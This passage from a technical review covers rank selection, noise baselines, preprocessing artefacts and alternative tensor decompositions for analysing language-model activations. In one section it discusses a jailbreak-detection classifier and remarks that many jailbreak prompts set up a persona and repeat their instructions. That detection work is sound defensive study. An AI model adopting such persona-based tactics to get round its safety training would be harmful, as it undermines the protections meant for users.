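Wang and colleagues used a less demanding version to choose the number of components for gene-expression data from 10,509 tumor samples. They tried ranks from 20 to 50 and compared the fit to all the samples with fits to random subsets of 9,000. They measured the share of components whose projection vectors, which turn a sample into component scores, had a cosine above 0.9 between the two fits, and the share whose context factors had a correlation above 0.99. They also checked whether the relationships between cancer types stayed similar across ranks. They chose rank 30, which did best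 on these measures.

This procedure tests more than restarts alone, and its comparison across ranks directly addresses non-nestedness. But each subset contained about 86% of the full data, so the two fits shared most of their sampling error. Fitting disjoint halves of the data would be a harder test. The researchers also used a single random seed for this analysis, so they did not measure stability across starting points.

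*Unsupervised EHR-based Phenotyping via Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2022), a review of methods for finding patterns in medical records, describes choosing the rank by stability as an uncommon but sensible supplement to other criteria. According to the review, a careless choice of rank can produce spurious patterns that do not recur.

### Held-out entries

Cross-validation measures how well the components predict data left out of the fit. In the speckled version, the analyst hides randomly chosen individual entries, fits the rest, and calculates the error on the hidden entries. Each regression in alternating least squares skips the hidden values. As the rank *R* rises, this error should fall while the new components capture structure, then rise once they mainly fit noise. The analyst chooses the rank with the lowest error, ideally averaged over several random masks.

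The analyst scatters the hidden entries so that some activations at every token remain visible. If all the activations at one token were hidden, the fit would have no data for estimating that token's factors. Estimating them afterward from the hidden activations would defeat the purpose of hiding them, because adding components would then always reduce the error. Hiding a random 10% of a 12 × 64 × 768 tensor leaves about 531,000 entries, many more than the 16,840 free parameters of a 20-component fit.

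The method assumes that errors in the hidden entries are independent of those in the visible ones, which is doubtful for the residual stream. Since each layer adds to the vector it receives, a value hidden at layer 6 is often close to the visible values at layers 5 and 7. A component that fits a peculiarity of one prompt can then predict the hidden value well, so the error on hidden entries may keep falling as the rank increases far beyond the useful one. Hiding blocks that cover several neighboring layers or tokens for some of the coordinates makes it harder for such a component to predict the hidden values.

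Even with independent errors, the rank that predicts best may not equal the number of internal features. If one feature changes direction from layer to layer, two components may predict the activations better than one. Cross-validation would then correctly select two components, but this would not show that the network has two features.

### Estimating the rank from a statistical model

Some recent methods estimate the rank directly by assuming more about how the data arose. da Silva, Mesquita and colleagues (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Tensor Ranks via Prior Predictive Matching*, derive a formula that needs no CP fit:

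$$R=\frac{v_{pq}\,m^2}{v_p\,v_q}$$

Here *m* is the mean entry of the tensor, *v*ₚ and *v*_q are the variances from modes *p* and *q* alone, and *v*ₚ_q is the extra variance from the two modes acting together. Each variance is proportional to *R*, and *m*² is proportional to *R*², so everything except *R* cancels.

The derivation assumes that all entries of a mode's factors are independent draws from one distribution. This is implausible for the residual stream, where a few coordinates are far larger than the rest and a feature's strength at one layer depends on its strength at the layer before. The formula also requires a nonzero mean, so subtracting the overall mean from the data, a common first step, would make the estimate zero.

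For data collected over time, *CP-factorization for high dimensional tensor time series and double projection iterations* (2026) proves that two estimators converge to the correct number of factors as the amount of data grows, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. The proof assumes that a CP model generated the signal.

Another strategy is to start with too many components and remove the unnecessary ones during the fit. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sparse-based Tensor CP Decomposition*, keep the factors in all but one mode at length 1 and penalize the number of nonzero factors in the remaining mode. They prove that minimizing this number gives the exact rank, but finding the true minimum is NP-hard in general. The exact rank is also not the goal for noisy activations, so the analyst has to accept some error, and the amount accepted affects how many components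 remain.

### A fixed rank for language models

Some analyses of activations do not select the rank from the data. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) used 20 components in all their experiments on eight language models, and used them as inputs to a classifier that detects attempts to bypass safety training. They chose 20 to balance expressiveness against efficiency and to keep the representations consistent across models.

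A fixed rank is reasonable when the components are used as inputs to a classifier. The classifier can work well even if components are merged or split, and keeping the number of inputs the same makes its scores easier to compare. But using the same rank does not ensure that components have the same meaning. A decomposition with 20 components might merge several features in one model and split a single feature in another, or do both in different layers of the same model. To interpret the components individually, one could repeat the analysis with 15 and 25 components, pair the components by their match scores, and report which ones persist.

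## How tensor shape and preprocessing create components

A component can persist across ranks and restarts even if it reflects only the tensor's shape or how the analyst preprocessed it. Calculations with random numbers show how large these artefacts can get.

### What shape alone determines

A 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of independent normal draws has rank two instead of three with probability exactly π/4, or about 79%. Breiding, Eggleston and Rosana (2024) credit this result to Göran Bergqvist in *Typical ranks of random order-three tensors*. *The Fascinating World of 2 × 2 × 2 Tensors* (2025) explains that the proof uses the expected number of real eigenvalues in the two-slice argument, which is π/2. Each tensor has either two real eigenvalues or none, so the probability of two is half the expected number.

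A rank is typical for a given shape if random tensors of that shape have it with positive probability. The 2 × 2 × 2 shape therefore has two typical ranks, whereas a matrix shape has only one, the full rank. Bergqvist and Forrester extended the calculation to two *N* × *N* slices in *Rank probabilities for real random N×N×2 tensors* (2011). Their formula gives a 26% chance of rank *N* for *N* = 4, 3.9% for *N* = 6 and 0.3% for *N* = 8. All other tensors of these shapes have rank *N* + 1, so two 8 × 8 slices of noise rarely have an exact decomposition into eight real components.

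Two covariance matrices always have an exact joint diagonalization, because their product in the two-slice argument has only real, positive eigenvalues. These eigenvalues estimate the ratios of variance between the two contexts, and sampling error alone can make them look interesting. Suppose an analyst estimates both matrices from the same Gaussian distribution, with 100 coordinates and 1,000 independent tokens per context. Every true ratio is 1, but random matrix theory predicts estimated ratios from about 0.39 to 2.5. The analyst would find directions whose variance seems to more than double in the second context.

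Larger noise tensors need many components, such as 768 for a 12 × 64 × 768 tensor. The rank stays large even after the feature mode is compressed to 200 coordinates. Each component then has 274 free parameters, so reproducing the 153,600 entries of a typical random tensor takes at least 561 components. Noise in a tensor of this size will not be an exact sum of 20 components, but a 20-component model can still fit part of it.

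### How much noise one component can absorb

Suppose that all the entries of an *I* × *J* × *K* tensor are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A standard inequality for Gaussian processes shows that the size of the best-fitting component is on average at most √*I* + √*J* + √*K*. The tensor's squared size is about *IJK*, so the component's share of it is at most about

$$\frac{(\sqrt{I}+\sqrt{J}+\sqrt{K})^2}{IJK}=\frac{(3.46+8+27.71)^2}{589{,}824}\approx 0.26\%$$

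for the 12 × 64 × 768 tensor. The true value cannot be much lower. A component that is nonzero at only one layer can match the strongest pattern in that layer's 64 × 768 matrix, which holds about 0.22% of the tensor's squared size.

The first principal component of the 768 × 768 feature unfolding has a singular value of about 2√768, which gives it a share of 0.52%, twice that of a CP component. Its share is larger because it has a separate strength for each of the 768 pairs of layer and token, while a CP component's strengths are products of 12 layer values and 64 token values.

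| Shape | Best CP component, at most | First principal component of the feature unfolding |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 10 × 768 | 1.28% | 1.62% |
| 12 × 64 × 768 | 0.26% | 0.52% |
| 24 × 64 × 768 | 0.14% | 0.38% |
| 12 × 64 × 1,536 | 0.22% | 0.38% |

Doubling the number of layers nearly halves the share that CP absorbs, but doubling the number of coordinates barely lowers it. For fixed layer and token factors, the best feature factor is a weighted sum of all the activation vectors. If the fixed factors have unit length, this sum consists of 768 independent, normally distributed numbers, so its squared length is about 768 even before the layer and token factors are optimized. Each additional coordinate adds another number that the feature factor can fit. Even with unlimited coordinates, the share cannot fall below 1/768, because there are only 768 pairs of layer and token.

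Tomioka and Suzuki (2014), in *Spectral norm of random tensors*, prove that for noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the size of the best component grows no faster than the square root of the sum of the mode lengths. In this example, the mode lengths sum to 844, of which the feature mode accounts for 768.

The longest mode doesn't necessarily dominate if some entries are noisier than others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Injective Norm Bounds for Inhomogeneous Gaussian Tensors and Sparse Extensions*, consider independent Gaussian entries with different variances. They show that two quantities determine the expected size of the best component, up to constants that depend only on the number of modes: the largest total variance along any line of entries parallel to a mode, and a term that reflects the largest individual entries.

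One unusually noisy coordinate can therefore create a large component even when the tensor is pure noise. If its standard deviation is 100 and that of the others is 1, its 12 × 64 matrix of layers and tokens contains a pattern of size about 100 × (√12 + √64), or 1,146. A component that matches this pattern accounts for about 16% of the tensor's squared size.

In the tensor with equal variances, a 20-component fit would explain at least about 4% of the variance. It could not explain more than 20 principal components would, which is at most about 10%. An analyst can use these shares to determine how large a component must be for its size alone to rule out uniform noise.

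### Smooth data

Real activations often change gradually from one layer or token to the next, and this smoothness can produce components with distinctive shapes. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a study by Shinn (2023) showing that PCA turns signals that are smooth in time or space, or that shift in time, into wave-shaped components even when the signals contain no oscillations.

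If the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, waves (Fourier modes) are the natural principal components, because shifting a wave changes only its phase. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives this link for physical systems that look the same at every point of a grid.

PCA can produce waves even from a process that depends on its starting point. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) analyzes a random walk, in which each step adds independent noise to the current position. The score on principal component *k* follows a cosine that completes *k*/2 cycles over the walk. Plotting one score against another gives smooth loops called Lissajous curves. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these predictions.

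#### What CP does with smooth layers

The residual stream is also a running sum, so a random walk is a useful null model for the layer mode. Suppose that each of 12 layers adds independent noise to every coordinate at every token. The covariance between two layers is then proportional to the number of the earlier one, since the noise up to that layer is all they share. PCA across layers gives these profiles:

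| Profile | Shape over the 12 layers | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises about eightfold and levels off | 81% |
| 2 | positive up to layer 8, then negative | 9% |
| 3 | changes sign twice | 3% |

The CP fit does not follow this sequence, because its layer factors need not be perpendicular. Each profile has its own 64 × 768 noise matrix, which a CP fit has to split into token and feature factors. Each matrix has 64 singular components, and the weakest one for profile 1 has about 2.7 times the squared norm of the strongest one for profile 2. A 20-component fit should therefore use nearly the same rising profile 20 times, with different token and feature factors.

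An analyst could easily read these as 20 features that strengthen with depth. Restarts would give the same layer profile but probably different token and feature factors, because the data hardly determine those factors when the layer factors are almost proportional. Agreement between restarts in the layer mode is therefore weak evidence when the data are smooth.

Subtracting each coordinate's average over the layers changes the dominant profile to half a cosine wave, negative in the first six layers and positive in the last six. This profile accounts for 62% of the remaining variance. The subtraction created the change of sign, which could be mistaken for a contrast between early and late processing.

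#### Small differences in timing

In *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) analyzed recordings of 832 neurons from two monkeys comparing vibrations. Several components related to the monkeys' decisions looked like derivatives of one another, probably because some neurons responded slightly later than others. A signal *f*(*t*) delayed by a small time *τ* is approximately *f*(*t*) − *τf*′(*t*), so different delays make the derivative appear as a second pattern.

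The same can happen in a language model if one feature appears at layer 6 for some tokens and at layer 7 for others. CP would then need two components to represent the feature, with different layer profiles but the same feature factor, and the data would not determine how to divide the feature between them.

More flexible methods can also produce such artefacts. Dyer and Kording mention jPCA, a variant of PCA for detecting rotations in neural activity, which has indicated rotations in data that contain none.

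### Centring and scaling

PCA normally starts by subtracting the average activation vector, but this can add a component to a CP decomposition. If the tensor is an exact sum of *R* components, the average over all layers and tokens for coordinate *k* is

$$m_k=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar a_r\,\bar b_r\,c_{kr}$$

where the bars denote averages over a factor's entries. Subtracting *m* from every activation vector is the same as adding a component with flat layer and token factors and the feature factor −*m*.

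Suppose there are two layers and two tokens, and a single feature *c* appears only at the second token of the second layer, with strength 4. The average vector is then *c*. Centring subtracts this average, which changes the strengths from (0, 0) and (0, 4) to (−1, −1) and (−1, 3), with one pair for each layer. The centred strengths need two components instead of one. Because both components share the feature factor *c*, there are infinitely many ways to choose them.

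Centring across a single mode avoids this. For every layer and coordinate, the analyst subtracts the average over tokens, which gives

$$x_{ijk}-\bar x_{i\cdot k}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_{ir}\,(b_{jr}-\bar b_r)\,c_{kr}$$

The number of components does not increase, and only the token factors change. In the example, the strengths become (0, 0) and (−2, 2), which one component can reproduce.

However, centring across one mode can still remove information. Centring across tokens removes any component that is equally strong at every token. It also turns the token factors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) into the same factor, (−1, 0, 1), so CP may no longer be able to separate two components that it could separate before. On the other hand, centring across prompts can remove a large pattern that has little to do with the question being studied. In the monkey recordings, about 90% of the signal variance was the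 same in all the experimental conditions.

Dividing every entry of a slice by the same number preserves the CP form. For instance, dividing each layer by its typical activation size changes only the layer factors of an exact decomposition.

### Growing activations and a few extreme values

Residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth, and least squares gives more weight to the layers where they are long. Suppose the vectors grow by the same factor at each layer and are ten times as long at layer 12 as at layer 1. The last three layers then account for 72% of the tensor's squared norm, and the first six account for 7.5%. A perfect fit to the first six layers would therefore reduce the error less than a mediocre fit to the last three. Dividing each layer's vectors by their typical length fixes this imbalance, but it amplifies the noise in the early layers along with the signal.

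Massive activations are harder to correct by scaling. Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 at the first token in eight of the 12 layers, and all other activations have a typical size of 1. Those eight numbers would make up 93% of the squared size of the 12 × 64 × 768 tensor. A single component could fit them exactly, with one nonzero entry in its token factor and one in its feature factor.

This component would recur across restarts and split halves, and even across prompts if the value is the same in all of them. It would reflect something real about the network but could not distinguish prompts. It would also distort any layer scaling based on average squared size. An analyst can fit the tensor with and without the tokens or coordinates responsible and report both results. Delisle and Tan's result for Qwen-2.5-7B showed that leaving out the first token is not always enough.

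### Prompt length and token position

Prompts usually differ in length, but a prompt × token × feature tensor needs the same number of token positions for every prompt, so analysts often pad the shorter ones with filler tokens or zeros. Kadali and Papalexakis padded prompts for their jailbreak classifier, which takes the prompt factors as input.

Padding can create a component that encodes length. Suppose that four prompts have 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens, that every real token has the same activation vector *m*, and that zeros fill the remaining positions up to 40. The activations contain no information about the content of the prompts. The best single component accounts for 83% of the squared size and has the feature factor *m*. Its other factors, divided by their largest values, are:

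| Prompt length | Prompt factor | Token positions | Token factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 1–10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 11–20 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 21–30 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 31–40 | 0.35 |

The prompt factor rises with prompt length. If the analyst first subtracts *m* from every position, including the padded ones, the padding changes from zero to −*m* and the real tokens become zero. The best component then encodes the amount of padding instead. Filler tokens can have a similar effect if their activation vectors are alike.

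A length component could help a classifier detect jailbreaks without representing harmful intent. Many of the jailbreaks that Kadali and Papalexakis examined establish a persona and repeat their instructions, which probably makes them longer than ordinary requests. A classifier given only the number of tokens would show how well length alone separates jailbreak prompts from benign ones. Matching the two groups by length would be a stronger control.

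Alternating least squares can also skip the padded positions as missing data. In the example with four prompts, one component with flat prompt and token factors would then fit all the real tokens exactly, and the length effect would disappear. Averaging each prompt over its real tokens also removes the padding, but averages over fewer tokens are noisier, so short prompts may still stand out. Some other decompositions allow prompts of unequal length.

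Even prompts of equal length may not line up. Suppose that a feature appears once in each of 100 ordinary prompts, at a random position among 64. A component has one token profile for all prompts, so it can represent the feature only in prompts where it appears at the same position. The most common position would typically account for about five prompts. Reproducing this single feature exactly would take about 50 components, one for each position where it appears. An analyst might interpret them as 50 position-specific features.

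### Surrogate tensors

Simple formulas can't cover every combination of smoothness, unequal variances and preprocessing. An analyst can instead generate surrogate tensors, which are random but share chosen statistics with the data, and decompose them in the same way. Elsayed and Cunningham developed a method of this kind for neural recordings in 2017. The method, tensor maximum entropy, keeps the averages and the covariances within each mode and makes the data as random as possible in all other respects. For a layer × token × feature tensor, it works as follows:

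1. Choose the averages that the surrogates should keep, such as the mean of each coordinate, and subtract them from the data.
2. Compute three covariance matrices: one between layers, one between tokens and one between coordinates. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of each.
3. Assign a variance to every combination of layer eigenvector *i*, token eigenvector *j* and feature eigenvector *k*, using the formula below.
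4. Draw an independent normal number with each of these variances, which gives a random array of the same size as the data.
5. Use the eigenvectors to rotate each mode of this array back to the original layers, tokens and coordinates, and add the averages.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 to generate many surrogates, say 999.

The variances in step 3 have the form

$$v_{ijk}=\frac{1}{\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_k}$$

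A numerical search finds values of α, β and γ that make the variances add up to the correct eigenvalues in every mode. Of all the distributions with the same covariances, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds as little further structure as possible. The surrogates match the covariances only on average, because their entries are random.

Surrogates keep the smoothness across layers, so their CP components should also have the rising layer profile of the random walk. If the components of the real data look the same, the layer covariance is enough to explain that profile.

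A surrogate does not preserve which layer, token and feature patterns belong together. Suppose the data consist of 20 equally strong components whose factors are orthogonal in every mode. The best single component then accounts for 5% of the squared norm, and 20 components reproduce the data exactly. The surrogates use the same 20 dimensions in each mode but fill the 20 × 20 × 20 core with independent noise. Their best single component accounts for at most about 2.25%, and an exact decomposition needs at least 138 components.

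The analyst compares the data with the surrogates on a statistic chosen in advance, such as the share of squared size that 20 components explain or the match score between split halves. If 4 of 999 surrogates score at least as high as the data, the *p*-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The analyst must also apply every step, including scaling and the choice of rank, to the surrogates. Someone who reports the most striking of 20 components should compare it with the most striking component of each surrogate.

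The result depends on which statistics the surrogates preserve. Tensor maximum entropy does not preserve the exact zeros at padded positions, so the data may differ from the surrogates only because of padding. Massive activations cause a similar problem because Gaussian draws are a poor match for a few fixed extreme values. If the analyst deals with both before generating surrogates, a low *p*-value shows that the covariances and averages do not explain the result. The surrogates cannot show whether training produced the extra structure, which requires comparisons with randomly initialized networks.

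## Whether activations fit the CP model

Surrogate tensors can reveal structure beyond averages and covariances, but CP separates that structure into features only if each feature has the form of a CP component. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee this, and recent measurements suggest that many features don't have that form.

### What the trilinear assumption requires

Suppose that a feature points in direction *d*ᵢ at layer *i* and has strength *s*ᵢⱼ at layer *i* and token *j*. It then adds *s*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢ to the activation vector. A single CP component can represent it only if

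$$d_i = c \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{ij} = a_i\,b_j$$

The first condition requires a feature to have the same direction at every layer. The second requires it to have the same layer profile at every token, so a feature that doubles between layers 3 and 4 at one token must double at every token where it appears. In a prompt × token × feature tensor, a feature must instead have the same token profile in every prompt.

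A feature that exists at only some layers does not break these rules, because its layer factor can be zero elsewhere. Such features are common. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), features in early layers tend to be low-level, such as whether a word starts with a certain letter, while later ones are more abstract. But a tensor covering the whole model needs components for every stage of processing. CP also cannot separate features confined to the same layer, because their layer factors are proportional.

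The best argument for fixed directions is the residual stream, where what one layer writes persists until another removes it. The argument for fixed profiles is that some changes between layers multiply a feature's strength by the same amount at every token. If the growth of activation vectors with depth does this, the layer factor can absorb it. However, if all features grew at the same rate, their layer factors would be proportional, so CP needs features that grow at different rates without changing direction.

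CP also assumes that when a component gets stronger or weaker across trials, it scales all coordinates equally. Pellegrino and colleagues simulated neurons whose responses to a stimulus strengthened or weakened during learning, each at its own rate. The pattern across neurons therefore changed from trial to trial, and fitting the data with CP took substantially more components than the two inputs that generated it.

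### Directions that change with depth

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked 17 concepts, such as negation and sarcasm, through 29 language models. For each concept, Henry took about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the concept's direction at each layer. Henry then divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where the concept stood out most, and compared the directions at each region's first and last layers. The average cosine between these two directions was 0.285, an angle of 73 degrees. If a feature were equally strong at two layers and its direction turned this far between them, the best single direction for both layers would capture only 64% of its squared magnitude.

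Two estimates of a direction at the same layer, from separate halves of the sentence pairs, had an average cosine of 0.970, so sampling error probably explains little of the change. The true gap between 0.970 and 0.285 may be somewhat smaller, because Henry measured 0.970 at the layers where the concepts stood out most, and estimates at the start of a region are likely to be noisier. The 0.285 also depends on how long the regions are. The largest change between adjacent layers hardly depends on region length, and the cosine there averaged 0.62.

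These results are strong evidence against one component per concept, but not against CP with more components. Suppose formal texts differ from informal ones in vocabulary, which the model represents mostly in early layers, and in tone, which it represents mostly in later ones. The difference between the average vectors for formal and informal texts would then turn from the vocabulary direction toward the tone direction across layers, even if both directions stayed fixed. Two CP components would describe the data exactly.

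Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior, give mixed evidence that layers share directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the vectors changed direction with depth in models of 28 to 34 layers, while the relations between vectors at the same layer stayed stable. One vector was an exception, keeping a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) provides better evidence for shared directions. In Gemma-3 12B, three vectors derived from different kinds of prompts had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from layers between 12 and 41. A fourth vector did not align with them.

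*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve reasoning and found that they worked about equally well at most layers. But the effect of an early vector, carried forward through the model, did not simply reproduce the vector trained for a later layer. This is weaker evidence of rotation, since two different features can improve the same behavior.

#### Matching features between layers

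Comparisons of SAEs trained on different layers are more favorable to CP, at least when the layers are close together. *Analyze Feature Flow* cites earlier work in which most residual-stream features stayed relatively unchanged across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically generated descriptions of matched features at layers 5 and 6. Their average similarity was 0.682 when the feature directions matched very strongly and 0.157 when they matched weakly. Most of the persistent features responded to a single token, such as the name "Cruz". Features that the model builds from context may be less stable.

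Descriptions alone are a poor way to match features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found three features at different layers of Llama 3.1 that shared the description "references to coffee" but responded differently to the same text about coffee.

Matching directions alone are also not enough to show that activations fit the CP model. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents, the learned units of an SAE, can have identical directions without ever being active together, and can be active in exactly the same pattern with perpendicular directions. The proof covers SAEs trained at the same layer, but latents from different layers can also be similar in only one of these ways. A CP component requires both, because its direction must persist across layers and its strengths across tokens must stay proportional.

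### Strengths that depend on both layer and token

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the activation vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. Each latent therefore had one direction throughout the model, but its strength could take any value at any layer and token. This allows the second condition to be examined separately from the first.

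If a latent's strengths had the form *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, the share of its activation at token *j* that falls in layer *i* would be

$$\frac{a_i\,b_j}{\sum_m a_m\,b_j}=\frac{a_i}{\sum_m a_m}$$

which is the same at every token. Lawson and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation spread over the layers at a single token, using the variance of the layer number, and divided this by the spread for all tokens combined. Under the CP model, the ratio would be 100%. They found values of about 1% to 10%. A latent was usually active at only one layer for a given token, but the layer differed between tokens.

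Rotation alone does not explain this. If a feature rotated the same way at every token, each latent would be active at the same layers every time, and the ratio would still be 100%. But the SAE may exaggerate the effect, because it allowed only 32 active latents per vector in these tests, and a feature that persists weakly can drop to zero. In larger models, latents tended to be active at more layers. Lawson and colleagues also tried translating each layer's vectors into a form closer to the final layer's before encoding them. This widened the spread at single tokens, but the overall pattern was similar.

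Attention can break the second condition because it moves information between tokens. Suppose a feature is present at token 3 throughout a 12-layer model, and an attention head copies it to token 9 at layer 7. The two tokens then have different layer profiles, so CP needs two components. If the copy keeps the original direction, the split between the components is arbitrary, as it is for a feature that appears slightly later at some tokens. If the head writes the copy in a different direction, the two components are unique, and an analyst could easily mistake them for unrelated features.

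### What CP returns when a feature rotates

Suppose a feature points along (1, 0) at layer 1, (0.71, 0.71) at layer 2 and (0, 1) at layer 3, with the same strength and token profile at all three layers.

A one-component fit uses the middle direction and captures two-thirds of the squared size. Its layer factor is proportional to (0.71, 1, 0.71), so the feature seems to peak at layer 2, although its strength is the same at every layer. Two components fit exactly. For example, one can be an "early" component along (1, 0), with layer factor (1, 0.71, 0), and the other a "late" component along (0, 1), with layer factor (0, 0.71, 1). Because both have the same token factor, infinitely many other pairs fit equally well. The shared token factor is also a sign that the components may not be separate features, since two separate features would rarely have identical strengths at every token.

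The warning disappears if the token profile changes a little between layers:

| | Direction | Strength at token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The tensor now has rank three, and each component covers one layer. The k-ranks are 3 for the layer factors, 3 for the token factors and 2 for the feature factors. They add up to 8, the minimum Kruskal's theorem requires for three components, so the decomposition is unique. An analyst would find three components with different directions, layers and token profiles, even though all three are pieces of one feature.

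The same can happen in a deeper model. A feature that turns within a plane over 12 layers, pointing along a different line at each, produces 12 unique components if its 12 token profiles are linearly independent. More data would make the estimates of these components more accurate but would not merge them into one.

### Looser models

Other decompositions relax one or both conditions. Each has its own uniqueness problem.

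#### PARAFAC2

Harshman proposed PARAFAC2 in 1972. For the slice *X*ᵢ of layer *i*, with one row per coordinate and one column per token, the model is

$$X_i = A_i D_i B^{\top}, \qquad A_i^{\top}A_i = \Phi \ \text{ for every } i$$

CP uses the same directions *A* at every layer. PARAFAC2 lets *A*ᵢ change between layers, but the matrix Φ fixes the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so the directions can only rotate together. This resembles the pattern that *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* describes for steering vectors, although a few vectors per model are not enough to establish that all angles stay fixed. PARAFAC2 would represent the first rotating feature above with a single component, but not the second, because it still requires each component to have one token profile.

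The changing mode can also have a different length in each slice, so PARAFAC2 can handle prompts of unequal length without padding. Each prompt is a slice with its own token factors, and Φ fixes how much the strengths of two components overlap. A fixed overlap is hard to believe for ordinary text, because "French text" and "French names" would have to overlap equally in every prompt.

The condition on Φ allows the components to be unique. Harshman and Margaret Lundy proved in 1996 that, with some further conditions on the factors, *R*(*R* + 1)(*R* + 2)(*R* + 3)/24 slices are enough to make *R* components unique, which means 5 slices for two components, 15 for three and 8,855 for 20. Simulations suggest that far fewer usually suffice, but with 12 layers as the slices, the proof covers only two components.

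#### Block terms

A block-term decomposition can keep each direction fixed and allow a more complicated map of strengths over layers and tokens:

$$x_{ijk}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}s^{(r)}_{ij}\,c_{kr}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}S^{(r)}\le L$$

CP is the case *L* = 1. With *L* = 2, one component can represent a feature that attention copied from token 3 to token 9 without changing its direction. If a feature can appear at any of 12 layers depending on the token, its token-by-layer map can have rank 12, and a small *L* will split the feature across several components.

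The two-slice argument extends to blocks, with each eigenvalue repeated *L* times. The blocks are unique if the layer factors of all the blocks together are linearly independent, the token factors are too, and no two directions are proportional. The data determine each block's strength map, but not how to split the map into *L* pieces. With 12 layers and *L* = 2, the layer factors can be linearly independent for at most six components. An analyst also has to choose *L*, which may differ between components.

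#### SliceTCA

SliceTCA, which Pellegrino and colleagues developed for neural recordings, combines three kinds of component. Each keeps a fixed profile in one mode and leaves the other two free. For activations, it has the form

$$x_{ijk}=\sum_{r}a_{ir}\,U^{(r)}_{jk}+\sum_{r}b_{jr}\,V^{(r)}_{ik}+\sum_{r}c_{kr}\,W^{(r)}_{ij}$$

The three sums can have different numbers of components. In the second sum, a component has one token profile but can point in a different direction at every layer. In the third, a component has one direction, but its strength can be different for every combination of layer and token.

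Pellegrino and colleagues identify two ambiguities. Components of the same kind can mix freely, as in any matrix factorization. Components of different kinds can also exchange material. For any layer profile *z*,

$$b_jV_{ik}+c_kW_{ij}=b_j\,(V_{ik}+z_i c_k)+c_k\,(W_{ij}-z_i b_j)$$

so an entire CP component, *z*ᵢ*b*ⱼ*c*ₖ, can move from one kind to the other without changing the fit. To choose one solution, Pellegrino and colleagues first minimize the reconstruction error, then the total squared size of the three sums, and finally make the components of each kind orthogonal and order them by variance. They prove that the result is unique under weak conditions if each step has a unique answer. As with PCA, this uniqueness comes from conventions that the network's features need not follow.

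SliceTCA can need far fewer components than CP. On recordings from mouse cortex and cerebellum, six sliceTCA components matched the performance of 18 CP components. But the components are also much larger, as these counts for a 12 × 64 × 768 tensor show:

| Model | What one component keeps fixed | Numbers per component |
|---|---|---|
| CP | direction, layer profile and token profile | 844 |
| Block term with *L* = 2 | direction | 920 |
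| SliceTCA, third sum | direction | 1,536 |
| SliceTCA, second sum | token profile | 9,280 |
| PARAFAC2 | token profile, and angles to other directions | about 9,300, before the constraint |
| SliceTCA, first sum | layer profile | 49,164 |

#### Directions that vary with context

Some features may change slightly between contexts rather than between layers. Mudrik, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Integration of Labels across Categories for Component Identification (MILCCI)*, give the example of a group of neurons that gains extra members during a hard task. A model with fixed components would give the group the same members on easy and hard trials, which would also distort the group's estimated activity over time. MILCCI gives each component a separate version for each condition and penalizes differences between versions. On simulated data with four components, it matched the true ones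 more closely than PARAFAC, Tucker and sliceTCA did, but the simulation included components that changed with the condition, which favored MILCCI. The method also needs labels for the conditions, and its results depend on how strongly its penalties encourage sparsity and similarity.

A tensor built by stacking covariance matrices from a single layer has no mode for depth or token position. But contexts in which "French text" and "French names" always occur together would violate the assumption that component strengths are uncorrelated, even if both directions were perfectly stable.

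### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one set of latent strengths. As Barez and colleagues explain, a latent can therefore represent a pattern that persists or changes across layers. For a token with latent strengths *z*, the reconstruction at layer *i* is

$$\hat{x}_i = D_i z + \beta_i$$

where βᵢ is a constant vector and the columns of *D*ᵢ are the latents' directions at that layer. CP would require each latent's columns to be multiples of one vector. A crosscoder leaves them free, so each latent has the form of a component in sliceTCA's second sum.

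Stacking the layers turns this into an ordinary matrix factorization, with one row for each pair of layer and coordinate. The components can therefore still be remixed with an invertible matrix *G*, however many layers there are. A crosscoder limits *G* only by requiring the strengths to be non-negative and mostly zero, since mixing the latents would usually produce negative or less sparse strengths. Any identifiability therefore depends on how sparse the true features are. Suvorikova and colleagues cite work showing that identically trained SAEs can learn different features.

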